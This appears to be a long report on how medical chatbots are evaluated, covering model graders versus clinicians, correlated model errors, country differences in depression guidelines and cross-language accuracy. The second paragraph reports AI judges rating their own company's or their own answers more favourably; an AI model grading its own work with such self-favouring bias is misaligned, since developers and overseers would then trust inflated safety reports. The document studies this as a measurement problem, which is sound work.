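In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, the researcher cut the second half of the user's last message and checked whether chatbots detected that something was missing. In a sample of 50 answers, the stricter of two independent clinicians rated 52% appropriate and the other rated 70%. Four AI models used as judges rated between 66% and 84% appropriate. A developer relying on the model judges would think its chatbot safer than the stricter clinician did.

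The judges also tended to favour models from their own company. For GPT-5.5 the effect was about ten percentage points, and excluding its own company's judge changed which of the four chatbots looked safest. In the German test, four of five models rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did. Yim and colleagues found a similar pattern in Chinese answers about wounds. GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 0.78 and doctors' answers 0.66, while human experts gave GPT-4o's answers 0.66 and the doctors' 0.98.

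Model graders rarely decline to judge an answer for lack of expertise. The German physicians also had that option, and they used it more often on questions they considered hard. Seven of the nine model graders declined at most 0.51% of the time, and two of the strongest never did.

### Does agreement show that an answer is right?

The four judges in the missing-information test agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa of 0.65 across 200 answers. But on the 50 answers that clinicians also rated, each judge's kappa with the human consensus was only between 0.20 and 0.43, so the judges' agreement with each other was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

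Models can make the same mistakes because they are trained on much of the same text. If many websites copy an outdated recommendation, models from rival companies may all be trained on it and repeat it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often more than 350 models made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, weaker models got too much credit because the key contained errors they shared, and better models were marked down on questions where the key was wrong.

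Adding more judges helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes in such a panel is roughly

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. The task wasn't medical, but the psychosis study fits the pattern. The jury's kappa of 0.74 there was no better than the 0.75 of its best member.

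Models sometimes barely agree when they grade the same answers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, asked three models to classify chatbots' answers to mental health questions, for example by whether they advised seeing a doctor. The average kappa was 0.118. One model's labels showed chatbots advising a doctor's visit more often when the patient's message lacked detail, while another's showed them doing so less often, and both differences were statistically significant. The three were small models, so this is weak evidence about the best graders today, but a study that used only one of the two conflicting models would have reported a significant result and missed the contradiction.

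Comparing a chatbot's English and Spanish answers has an extra weakness, because both come from the same model and may share errors. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of universal questions wrong in each language. If the errors were independent, both answers would be wrong only 0.25% of the time, so a comparison would expose nearly every error, but it would expose none if the chatbot made the same errors in both languages.

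Disagreement between a chatbot's answers in different languages is more informative than agreement. If a chatbot says in English that cranberries can prevent urinary tract infections and says in Spanish that they can't, a tester can tell without an answer key that one answer is wrong, but a clinician still has to decide which one. When the correct answer depends on the country, a mismatch may not be an error.

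### Looking answers up

Published sources are attractive because qualified people have often already worked out the answers. Experts had settled the cranberry question, for example, before anyone tested a chatbot on it.

Fact-checkers publish verdicts, with evidence, on claims that are spreading, such as rumours about vaccines. These verdicts can be used to test chatbots for false statements. But few rumours resemble a question like "I have mild depression. Should I take an antidepressant?" The verdicts also can't be used to identify what an answer left out.

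Official registers list the medicines a country's regulator has licensed and their approved uses. Because they are public and specific to a country, they are a good answer key for questions such as whether a drug is licensed for depression in India. A licence doesn't show whether the drug is a better first choice than another drug or a talking therapy, or whether it suits the person asking. For example, lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for binge-eating disorder. But as Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curbside Chatbots*, it carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and bulimia can look much like binge-eating disorder in a short message.

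Exam keys and online forums can save clinicians time, but two teams that used them still needed medical experts to make a sound test. When the Polish researchers turned exam questions into open ones, they found that the official answer might no longer be the only correct one. Yim and colleagues used several collections, one of which came with answers from online forums, and they added two answers from board-certified dermatologists to each question in it.

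### Doing without an answer key

Flathers and colleagues, most of them at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, argue that there should be no answer key for mental health questions on which experts disagree. They say a panel's key would present one side of an unresolved dispute as the truth, and that waiting for a consensus is no better, because people are already taking chatbots' advice and the consensus may never come. In November 2026 they published an audit of 41 language models from eight companies that recorded what the models recommended without defining a correct answer.

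The researchers wrote 19 short case descriptions. Seventeen covered conditions such as major depression, panic disorder and schizophrenia, and two described people who probably needed no treatment, one under ordinary stress and one whose spouse had died three weeks earlier. Each case had three versions, in which a clinician described a patient, a caregiver described a loved one, or a person described themselves in casual, misspelled English. The researchers paired each version with five questions. One was an open question about what the model would recommend, and the others were about medications, therapies, procedures and apps. They sent each of the 285 resulting prompts to every model three times and collected 35,055 responses.

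Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, listed every treatment or resource in each response and recorded whether the response recommended it. On 200 responses, its agreement with human coders on whether a response advised against a treatment was 0.83 on a scale similar to kappa, compared with 0.84 between the coders. In a second part of the audit, 29 of the models rated treatments from long lists on a scale of −3 to +3 for the same vignettes.

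The models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well, and they suggested little for the person under stress. But their advice depended heavily on who was asking. They suggested seeing a professional in 95% of responses to patients and caregivers and 66% of responses to clinicians. The difference between audiences was especially large for lisdexamfetamine for binge eating.

| Share of responses | Clinician asks | Caregiver asks | Patient asks |
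|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend lisdexamfetamine when asked about medications | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| Recommend lisdexamfetamine when asked an open question | 92% | 36% | 18% |
| Use the brand name Zoloft when naming sertraline, an antidepressant | 17% | 29% | 35% |

Patients usually heard about the drug if they asked about medications, but not if they asked what to do. Clinicians also got more detail, with a dose given in 70 of 240 mentions to them, compared with 4 of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers. Part of this gap may come from the wording of the questions, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 conditions and the patient's version named it in only seven.

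The phrasing of a question also changed which treatments came up. Deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, was recommended in 95% of responses when the user asked about procedures for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and in 13% when the question was open-ended. The models rated it −1.8 as a first choice. Most responses that mentioned it reserved it for people for whom other treatments had failed.

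For users in other countries, the most relevant finding is which authorities the models cited. The FDA appeared in 19.9% of all responses, 30% of responses about medications, and 45% of responses about procedures. Other national regulators appeared in fewer than 0.1%. NICE and the acronym APA each appeared in about 3%, almost always in answers to clinicians. Responses about therapy rarely cited any official body, but 47% described an option as "evidence-based" and 26% described one as the "gold standard".

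The team sent every message in American English from American accounts and never named a country, so a model might reasonably have assumed an American user. The audit therefore can't show what someone in Leeds or Delhi would see, but it suggests that when a user gives no location, the models' answers often rest on an American standard. Without an answer key, the answers would still rest on that standard, and nobody would check whether it suits the user.

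This kind of audit can find differences in how models answer different askers, gaps between what a model recommends and how it rates the same treatment, and changes after a company updates its model. It can also start before experts agree on an answer. It can't show whether 18% is too few or too many patients to tell about lisdexamfetamine, and Flathers and colleagues say they can't answer that. If all 41 models gave the same bad advice, the audit would find strong agreement but not the error.

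Experts who disagree about the best treatment often agree about the worst, which also weakens the case against answer keys. Flathers and colleagues relied on this agreement themselves. A psychiatrist approved the vignettes, specialists reviewed the lists of treatments, and the team included lobotomy and conversion therapy to mark the bottom of the scale. Two psychiatrists might disagree about whether to offer someone with mild depression a tablet or a talking therapy first, but both would object to an antidepressant on its own for someone with a history of mania. An answer key can mark that last treatment as wrong without ranking the two options for mild depression.

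### Who should do what

Clinicians are most useful before the grading starts. Once a clinician has written the criterion "warns about past episodes of mania", a model only has to check for that warning, without having to work out unaided that an answer should include it. Models can then apply the criteria to thousands of answers, record which treatments the answers recommend, and repeat the checks whenever a company updates its chatbot. They can also flag contradictions between answers in different languages for clinicians to settle.

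Clinicians then need to grade a sample of real answers so that testers can check the model grader on each criterion and in each language. The sample need not be expensive. When experts rated whether answers addressed the question, Soni and Demner-Fushman found that one rating per answer ranked systems nearly the same as three, with a tau of 0.96. The model grader should come from a different company than the chatbot, and a clinician should make any safety judgment that the criteria don't spell out.

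The clinicians also have to know the country where the user lives. A model grader can apply English or American criteria, but its agreement with one group of clinicians is no evidence that it is using the right criteria for the user.

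## How much does treatment guidance for depression differ between countries?

National guidelines agree on much of the treatment of depression, including the most common first drug. They disagree more about mild depression, the subject of the example question, "I have mild depression. Should I take an antidepressant?"

Gabriel, de Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Pharmacological treatment of depression*, compared six guidelines in detail. They chose four because these scored at least 80% for rigour of development on a standard checklist. The four came from the health ministries of Chile and Colombia, NICE in England, and the Institute for Clinical Systems Improvement (ICSI) in the United States. They included the other two, from the Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT, 54%) and the American Psychiatric Association (46%), because both are well known and widely accepted.

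All six guidelines listed selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), a common class of antidepressant that includes sertraline and fluoxetine, as a first-line treatment. They had less in common beyond that.

| Guideline | Prefers treatment without drugs for mild depression | First-line drugs noted besides SSRIs | Covers suicide risk linked to drug treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Yes | None | No |
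| Colombia | Yes | Amitriptyline, mirtazapine | Yes |
| England | Yes | None | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Mirtazapine, agomelatine, mianserin, milnacipran | No |
| United States (ICSI) | No | Mirtazapine | No |
| United States (psychiatrists) | No | Mirtazapine | Yes |

A "No" in the table means that the guideline had no such recommendation, not that it advised the opposite. These gaps still matter to testers, because a rubric that clinicians wrote from the Chilean guideline alone might not mention suicide risk, and a chatbot that left out the warning would then lose no points.

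Chile and Colombia disagreed most sharply about amitriptyline, a tricyclic. Tricyclics are an older class of antidepressant with more side effects and a greater danger in overdose. Colombia's guideline made amitriptyline the first choice unless the patient had a medical reason to avoid tricyclics, while Chile's listed tricyclics as contraindicated. The two health ministries both produced their guidelines in Spanish in 2013, so a single Spanish answer key could match only one of them on this point.

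### What newer guidelines advise

Some of these guidelines are now out of date. England replaced its guideline in 2022, and the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update* replaced the 2016 edition that Gabriel and colleagues used. The table below compares the newer guidelines with the older ones. The drug entries for Germany, the American psychiatrists and the World Health Organization (WHO) come from *Tricyclic antidepressants for major depressive disorder* (Vos, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed seven guidelines. SNRIs are a newer class of antidepressant that includes venlafaxine.

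| Guideline | Date | First step for mild depression | First-choice drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| England (NICE) | 2022, amended 2025 | Guided self-help, and an antidepressant only if the person makes an informed choice to have one | An SSRI for most people |
| Germany | Version 3.2, 2023 | Guided self-help, supportive conversations or an online programme | SSRIs, SNRIs or tricyclics (2015 edition) |
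| Canada (CANMAT) | 2023 | A talking therapy, an antidepressant or supervised exercise | Several, including sertraline, escitalopram and bupropion |
| United States (psychiatrists) | 2010 | A talking therapy or an antidepressant | SSRI, SNRI, mirtazapine or bupropion |
| United States (physicians) | 2023 | Cognitive behavioural therapy | One of the newer antidepressants |
| WHO | 2012 | No antidepressant at first | SSRIs, SNRIs or tricyclics |
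| Colombia | 2013 | Treatment without drugs | Amitriptyline |
| Chile | 2013 | Treatment without drugs | An SSRI |

In England, NICE's *Depression in adults* (2022) lists 11 possible first treatments for "less severe" depression. The committee ordered them by effectiveness, cost and practicality. The first is guided self-help, in which a trained practitioner supports someone through structured materials over six to eight sessions. Group and individual talking therapies follow, then group exercise. SSRIs are ninth. All 11 are acceptable, but NICE advises doctors not to routinely offer an antidepressant.

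Germany's national guideline, NVL-Programm's *Unipolare Depression* (2022), gives similar advice. It recommends that doctors offer guided self-help, conversations that use psychotherapeutic techniques, or online programmes that a professional prescribes and monitors. They should not normally start with an antidepressant. The panel made exceptions for people who have done well on antidepressants before, who are at risk of more severe depression, or who don't want the milder options. It also worded the milder options as an offer, so that nobody has to complete them before getting other treatment. Patient representatives on the panel had reported that people sometimes felt forced to.

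Canada's advice seems to have moved the other way. Gabriel and colleagues counted the 2016 CANMAT guidelines among those that preferred treatment without drugs for mild depression. According to Progress in Mind's *What's new 2023 CANMAT depression guidelines*, the 2023 edition allows either a talking therapy or medication first, depending on preference, availability and cost. The Government of British Columbia (2026) takes the same approach in an April draft guideline, telling doctors to choose by severity, preference and availability.

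The United States has no single national guideline. The American Psychiatric Association's 2010 guideline accepts either an antidepressant or a talking therapy for mild depression. In 2023 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, suggested cognitive behavioural therapy alone, in a conditional recommendation based on low-certainty evidence. American doctors also read foreign advice, such as the summary of the Canadian guideline that Coles and Wise published in *American Family Physician* (*Management of Major Depressive Disorder in Adults*, 2025).

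WHO writes its advice for every country, including those with few specialists. According to its public fact sheet, people with mild depression do not need antidepressants. WHO has updated mhGAP, its programme for guiding health workers who are not mental health specialists, since it published the 2012 text in the table.

### Exercise, herbal remedies and length of treatment

Guidelines that favour exercise for depression give it different roles. Rogers and Dean (2025), in *Priority of nutrition and exercise in depression management*, compared the advice of nine national and international bodies, eight of which mentioned aerobic exercise. Canada recommends supervised exercise on its own as a first-line treatment for mild depression, in sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, three or four times a week, for at least nine weeks. In England, group exercise is one of the 11 options, usually more than once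 a week for ten weeks. Australia and New Zealand encourage exercise for all patients as an addition to other treatment. Under Scotland's 2010 guideline, doctors may consider it.

If a chatbot recommended only supervised exercise to someone with mild depression, a Canadian clinician could mark the answer correct, while an Australian clinician might mark it incomplete.

The recommended amount of therapy differs too. NICE says individual cognitive behavioural therapy for less severe depression usually consists of eight sessions. Coles and Wise report that the Canadian guideline recommends 12 to 16 sessions for most patients, twice a week for the best results.

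St John's wort, a herbal remedy, is a harder case for an answer key because NICE accepts that it may help in less severe depression but tells professionals not to prescribe or recommend it. NICE's reasons are that products vary in strength, the right dose is uncertain, and the herb can interact seriously with other drugs, including hormonal contraceptives and anticoagulants. German regulators, by contrast, have licensed some St John's wort products as medicines for depression. If a chatbot said "it may help, but check with a pharmacist first", the advice would be sensible in Germany but more encouraging than NICE's guidance in England.

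Guidelines differ less on how long to take an antidepressant. Four of the six in the 2020 comparison recommended continuing treatment for about six months after recovery, and England's current guideline keeps that as a minimum.

### What counts as mild?

The word "mild" can also cover different people in different places. NICE (2022) classed depression as less severe if the person scored below 16 on the PHQ-9, a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and as more severe otherwise. A score of 10 to 14 therefore counts as less severe under NICE's cutoff but as moderate under the questionnaire's usual bands.

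Suppose someone scores 14. In England, that score counts as less severe depression, for which a doctor should not routinely offer an antidepressant. In Germany, a doctor who judged the same person to be moderately depressed would follow advice that recommends psychotherapy and medication equally strongly. The two countries could therefore differ clearly on this patient, even though their guidance on mild depression looks almost identical in the table above.

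German doctors judge severity from symptoms and not from the questionnaire alone, so the two systems don't match exactly. A user who types "I have mild depression" may also be repeating a doctor's diagnosis, reporting a score from a website or guessing. A good reference answer should make clear which meaning it uses.

### Why do the guidelines differ?

Vos and colleagues found that all seven depression guidelines they reviewed considered tricyclics about as effective overall as SSRIs and SNRIs, but more dangerous in overdose and with more side effects. The panels weighed these harms differently. England, Canada and the American psychiatrists made tricyclics a second or third choice because of them, while Germany's 2015 guideline and WHO's 2012 guideline still listed tricyclics among the first choices.

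Drug licensing explains some of the other differences. The US Food and Drug Administration has never approved agomelatine or mianserin, and it has approved milnacipran only for fibromyalgia, a pain condition. American panels therefore had little reason to recommend these drugs for depression. Licence changes can also make a guideline out of date. In July 2023 the German panel deleted a passage saying that esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that has not responded to other drugs, was available only to inpatients and day patients.

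Cost was decisive in Colombia, where the panel adapted earlier English and Canadian guidelines but chose amitriptyline based on economic studies. It included sertraline and mirtazapine after comparing their cost with the healthy years of life patients gained. England's committee also considered cost when it ranked its 11 options, and it tells doctors to consider the least resource-intensive one first.

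The supply of therapists matters particularly for mild depression. The German panel recommended low-intensity help partly because it avoids long waits and keeps therapy places free for people who need more. The panel also noted that trained staff who were not doctors delivered some of the treatment in the trials, which was not possible in Germany outside a study. England's first option relies on such staff. Advice based on England's guidance may therefore refer to a service that a user in Germany can't find.

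Insurance coverage can also change which answer is correct. Rosenfluh's *Der Hausarzt ist sehr wichtig für die Psychiatrie* (2026), a Swiss medical article, advises a short period of monitoring for mild depression, followed by low-intensity help. It reports that compulsory Swiss health insurance can cover certain online programmes from July 2026, so a previously correct answer about how to get one could have become outdated that month.

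Panels also grade evidence differently. Gabriel and colleagues found that the Canadian panel used its own scale instead of GRADE, and that Chile used a simplified system while moving to GRADE. The differences are clearest in advice for people whose first antidepressant has not worked. Chile strongly recommended adding lithium, while Colombia recommended it only weakly.

Even under one system, a strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. The German panel rated the evidence for low-intensity help as moderate to very weak. In reviews covering four trials and 807 people, the odds of recovery were about 1.7 times as high with guided self-help as with standard care, but more people dropped out. The panel still made a strong recommendation because the help was unlikely to do harm and placed little burden on patients. In England, a coalition of stakeholders raised serious concerns about the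 methodology of two earlier drafts of the guideline during five years of consultation, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs.

Finally, some differences may exist only because the guidelines were written at different times. The American Psychiatric Association's guideline is 12 years older than England's, so the two panels did not have the same studies to review.

These causes shouldn't all have the same weight in an answer key. Licences, prices and services affect what a user can do, so a local answer should reflect them. Differences that come from an old publication date or an unusual grading scale are unrelated to the user's circumstances. A team that copies each country's guideline into its key will copy both kinds of difference, and a clinician who knows the country has to separate them.

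That clinician also has to know when local habits differ from the local guideline. Yamada, Motoyama and colleagues (2022), in *A dissemination and education programme to improve the clinical behaviours of psychiatrists*, describe this problem in Japan, which had no depression guideline until 2012 and where psychiatrists usually relied on their own experience. At 84 institutions, only 58.6% of inpatients with depression were on a single antidepressant, and only 25.1% had no prescription for anxiety or sleeping drugs. One-day courses for 607 psychiatrists improved their self-reported adherence to the guidelines, although only 140 answered the questionnaire two years later. If Japanese psychiatrists had relied on experience to validate an answer, they might have approved prescribing that their own guideline discouraged.

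### Osteoporosis

Depression might be unusual, since psychiatrists often disagree and no blood test can resolve their disagreements. Osteoporosis, which weakens the bones, is a useful comparison because doctors can measure bone density with a scan.

*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares the American guideline with the one for German-speaking countries. Both aim to find people whose fracture risk is high enough to need treatment. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten variables. The German-language guideline uses a tool that includes bone density, sex, age and about 50 other variables.

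A patient who asks "My scan shows low bone density. Do I need medication?" could get a different answer in Texas than in Germany if she has a risk factor that only one tool counts. FRAX also has separate versions for different countries because fracture rates vary, so the same patient details can produce different risk estimates.

Bui and colleagues describe the differences as meaningful but not fundamental, and attribute them partly to social and economic conditions and subjective preferences. The two guidelines would give the same advice for most patients at very high or very low risk. They are most likely to differ on patients near the threshold for treatment, much as the depression guidelines differ most on mild cases.

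### One question, three countries

Here is what a good answer to the question about mild depression would contain in England, Germany and the United States.

A person in Leeds should learn that guided self-help is the option to consider first, with talking therapies and group exercise as alternatives. An antidepressant is not usually the first step, but the person can still choose one after hearing about its benefits and harms.

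A chatbot should tell a person in Leipzig that doctors there usually offer guided self-help, supportive conversations or a prescribed online programme before an antidepressant. They may offer one sooner if antidepressants have helped before, if the depression is likely to get worse, or if the person doesn't want the other options.

A person in Texas should learn that either talking therapy or an antidepressant can be a reasonable first treatment for depression, and that the more recent physicians' guideline leans towards therapy.

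All three answers should also cover the delay before antidepressants work, withdrawal symptoms, past episodes of mania and urgent help for thoughts of suicide. Much of the answer is therefore the same across countries, and the differences are mostly in which treatment comes first and where to get it.

The next table shows how three possible chatbot answers would fare.

| Chatbot's advice | England | Germany | United States |
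|---|---|---|---|
| Try treatment without drugs first, and consider an antidepressant if that doesn't help or you prefer one | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| An antidepressant and a talking therapy are equally good first steps | Conflicts with the guideline | Conflicts with the guideline | Acceptable to the psychiatrists, but not the physicians' preferred option |
| You must finish a self-help course before you can have an antidepressant | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

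The first answer is acceptable in all three countries, so a cautious chatbot could do well on this question without knowing where the user lives, which favours a single answer key. But the second answer would also be correct under a key based on the 2010 American guideline, and testers using that key would not notice that the advice conflicts with guidance in England and Germany. The first answer is also too vague to act on, because it doesn't tell the person in Leeds or Leipzig which service to contact.

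### What a reference answer must record

A reference answer needs a label showing its source. Without one, nobody can tell whether a chatbot's conflicting answer is wrong or reflects another country's advice or more recent information.

| Record | England | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | NICE guideline NG222, recommendation 1.5.3 | *Unipolare Depression*, recommendations 5-1 and 5-4 | American Psychiatric Association's guideline for major depressive disorder |
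| Version and date | Published June 2022, reworded October 2025 | Version 3.2, July 2023 | Third edition, 2010, reaffirmed October 2015 |
| Strength | "Do not routinely offer", with no printed grade | Strong for low-intensity help, weaker against starting with an antidepressant | Highest of three grades, for either treatment |
| Reason to check again | NICE will review it if important new evidence appears | Expires by 29 September 2027 | The physicians' 2023 guideline prefers therapy |

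The version of a guideline matters even when the advice seems unchanged. NICE's summary *Discussing first-line treatments for less severe depression* (2022) advises doctors not to routinely offer antidepressants first "unless that is the person's preference". According to *Update information* (2022), NICE amended the recommendation in October 2025 to clarify it. The recommendation is now to offer an antidepressant only if that is the person's "informed preference".

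That one word could change a chatbot's score. If a user adds, "I'd rather just take a tablet," a chatbot following the 2022 wording could reply that this was a good enough reason to ask a doctor for one. Under the current wording, it should first explain the benefits, harms and alternatives. A clinician updating the rubric might add a criterion for that explanation, and a chatbot that passed the old test could then fail the new one.

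The date of a guideline's last review is also worth recording, because an old guideline may still be valid. NICE reviewed its depression guideline on 30 January 2026 and decided not to update the recommendations. NICE also says that applying them is not mandatory and that professionals should consider each patient's needs and preferences. A reference answer that changed "do not routinely offer" to "never take" would be stricter than its source.

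Translation can easily obscure the strength of a recommendation. The German guideline uses "soll" for a strong recommendation and "sollte" for a weaker one, and a translator could write "should" for both. An answer key that cites "APA guidelines" is also ambiguous, because the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association have each published a depression guideline.

Someone must keep these records current, which adds to the cost of the data. But a clinician can write down most of the information in a few minutes while the guideline is open.

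### Whose standard did tests of depression treatment use?

Two tests of language models on depression treatment used clinicians' judgment as the standard, but neither can show whether a model's advice fits the user's country.

For *Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression* (2025), Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues wrote 20 cases of people whose depression had not responded to treatment. For each case, two expert psychopharmacologists ranked the five best next treatments and listed poor or dangerous ones. The researchers then gave the cases to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, along with a summary of published guidelines. Varying the patients' sex and race made no meaningful difference to the results.

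| Who chose the treatment | Matched the experts' first choice | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model with guideline summary | 114 of 320 (35.6%) | 0.34 |
| Community clinicians | 12 of 91 (13.2%) | 0.10 |
| Other expert psychopharmacologists | 9 of 140 (6.4%) | 0.03 |

It is likely that several next steps were reasonable and that the answer key reflected the preference of the two experts who wrote it. If their first choice were the only correct answer, other experts would have been wrong 94% of the time and done worse than ordinary clinicians. The two experts may also have relied on the same guidelines that the model had in its summary, which would help explain why the model agreed with them more often than their colleagues did.

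The list of poor treatments is a better standard because experts tend to agree more about what to avoid. The model never chose a treatment on that list.

In the 2020 comparison of guidelines, recommendations differed widely on what to do when a first drug fails. Five of the six guidelines recommended adding an antipsychotic, but Chile's did not include that option. A ranking by two experts would hide such differences unless the researchers recorded which country's practice the experts had in mind.

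In *Evaluating the Clinical Reasoning Capabilities of AI Language Models* (2025), Mok, Sasidharan and colleagues at a hospital in Singapore tested ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, on one case, a 50-year-old man with serious heart disease, depression and passive thoughts of suicide. Two psychiatrists compared the answers with "established guidelines", which the published abstract does not name. Both chatbots diagnosed depression, recommended medication with psychotherapy and chose sertraline because it is relatively safe for the heart.

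The psychiatrists judged the answers largely accurate, but this patient's case could not have revealed a mismatch between countries. SSRIs were a first-line choice in all six guidelines that Gabriel and colleagues compared. Colombia's guideline put amitriptyline, a tricyclic, first, but it listed sertraline for patients who should not take tricyclics, including many people with heart disease. A chatbot drawing only on American guidance would therefore have given the same answer as one drawing on all six guidelines.

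A healthy adult with mild depression would have been a more revealing case. The researchers could have told the chatbots that the patient lived in England, then in Canada, and checked whether the advice changed and whether it matched each country's guideline.

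## Are chatbots' health answers less accurate in some languages?

In 2023 the model behind ChatGPT gave clearly worse health answers in Hindi and Chinese than in English. The strongest models of the past two years show little or no gap in accuracy between English and Chinese, French or Polish. Many smaller models still do much worse outside English, and few researchers have tested any model in languages with little text online. Some studies checked only whether a model's answers agreed across languages, not whether they were accurate.

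### A large gap in 2023

For *Better to Ask in English*, Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023) machine-translated 2,070 health questions from three English collections into Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. Each question came with a reference answer from a health website or drug reference, such as the frequently asked questions on sites linked to the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers put the questions to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, then gave it the reference answers and asked how its own answers compared. This table adds up the results for the three collections.

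| GPT-3.5's answer, compared with the reference answer | English | Spanish | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller and better suited to the question | 1,857 | 1,651 | 1,599 | 1,124 |
| Less full or less well suited | 119 | 237 | 242 | 586 |
| Neither similar nor contradictory | 83 | 153 | 163 | 249 |
| Contradictory | 11 | 29 | 66 | 111 |

Chatbots' answers rarely contradicted the reference answer in any language, but they did so about ten times as often in Hindi (5.4% of answers) as in English (0.5%). It was more common for an answer to be less complete or less appropriate than the reference answer, which happened with 28% of answers in Hindi and 6% in English.

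GPT-3.5 graded its own answers, so its weak Hindi could have made the grades less accurate too. Medical experts checked 103 of the grades in each language, and theirs matched GPT-3.5's about 94% of the time in English and 95% in Spanish, but only 78% in Chinese and 84% in Hindi. The team also found only two qualified checkers for Chinese and one for Hindi, so the evidence is weakest for the two languages where the accuracy gap looks largest.

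In another experiment, the team showed GPT-3.5 a question with either its correct answer or a wrong one and asked whether the answer was correct, so the results did not depend on a grader. On the largest collection, GPT-3.5's macro F1 was 0.85 in English and Spanish, 0.73 in Chinese and 0.65 in Hindi. The gap between languages was therefore real, but OpenAI has replaced GPT-3.5 several times since.

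### Judging short claims

Garg and Fetzer's test of authorised food claims covers the most languages, 21. On average, the seven models accepted about 97% of the claims in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian. Accuracy tended to be lower the less a language's grammar resembled that of English, and it fell most steeply for Mistral and Phi-4, two of the open models.

The list contained only true claims, so a model that was more likely to reject any claim in Persian would score lower there, even though the same tendency would help it reject false claims. The eight-point gap between English and Persian could therefore reflect this tendency, a lack of knowledge, or both.

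Garg and Fetzer also tested the models on 9,088 true and false claims that journalists had checked, on topics such as COVID-19 and abortion. They did this only in English, so the test can't show a gap between languages. The models got between 28% and 44% of these claims wrong, compared with about 3% of the food claims in English, which is a bigger difference than the eight points between languages.

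The chatbots were about equally accurate in Chinese and English in the yes-or-no test by Wu and colleagues. Grok got 146 of the 150 questions right in English and 139 in Chinese, while DeepSeek got 140 right in English and 144 in Chinese. No chatbot's accuracy differed significantly between the two languages after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The only language difference that remained significant was in clarity, as clinicians found DeepSeek's English answers harder to understand than its Chinese ones.

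The questions were easy enough that a real gap between languages might not have shown, because a chatbot that gets 95% right in one language has little room to do better in another. Six of the 11 chatbots could search the web, so their scores partly reflect what they could find in each language.

### Open answers that clinicians graded

Two teams of physicians tested models on longer diagnostic problems. For *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues gave six models 30 case descriptions in matching Polish and English versions. Two physicians wrote a scoring rubric for each case, and an experienced family doctor checked it. The score, out of 24, covered the diagnoses a model suggested, its reasons for and against each, the tests it proposed, its final diagnosis and whether it would send the patient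 to hospital.

Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models*, wrote 180 cases in French and then translated them into English, the reverse of what most researchers do. Two physicians gave each answer from five models a score out of 18 for reasoning and diagnosis.

| Model | Other language | Lost outside English, as a share of the maximum score |
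|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Polish | 0% |
| Bielik 11B | Polish | 1.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Polish | 11.6% |
| Meditron3 70B | Polish | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Polish | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Polish | 28.0% |
| o3 | French | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | French | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | French | 2.7% |
| BioMistral 7B | French | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | French | 5.1% |

The differences for GPT-5, Bielik and o3 were too small to distinguish from zero. The other eight models did better in English. Each team used its own scale, so the French and Polish percentages aren't directly comparable. But the French result shows that models can do better in English even when the questions were first written in another language.

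A model with a small gap between languages can still give poor answers. Bielik, a model built for Polish, averaged only about 11 points out of 24 in both Polish and English. GPT-5 averaged 19.3 in Polish, more than any of the other five models averaged in English.

The models lost points mostly in their reasoning, so grading only the final diagnosis would have missed most of the difference between the languages. Qwen2.5 lost 28% of the available points in Polish, but its final diagnosis was right in 75% of Polish cases, compared with 80% in English. It did worse in Polish at listing other plausible diagnoses, justifying them and choosing tests. In French, only Llama showed a detectable gap in the final diagnosis.

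Both near-zero results are somewhat uncertain. With 30 cases, the data are compatible with a GPT-5 gap of up to about two points in either direction. GPT-5 also named the right final diagnosis in 97% of English cases and 90% of Polish ones, a difference of a few patients that may be due to chance. In the French study, o3's typical score was a perfect 18 in both languages, so harder cases might have revealed a gap.

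The most recent test, *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* (Cao, Liang and colleagues, 2026), covers patients' own questions about a condition in which bone in the hip joint dies, which can destroy the joint. The researchers collected 36 questions from sources including guidelines and social media, prepared them in English and adapted them into Chinese. Two orthopaedic specialists used clinical guidelines to list what an accurate answer to each question had to contain, and a third settled their disagreements. The team then tested six leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

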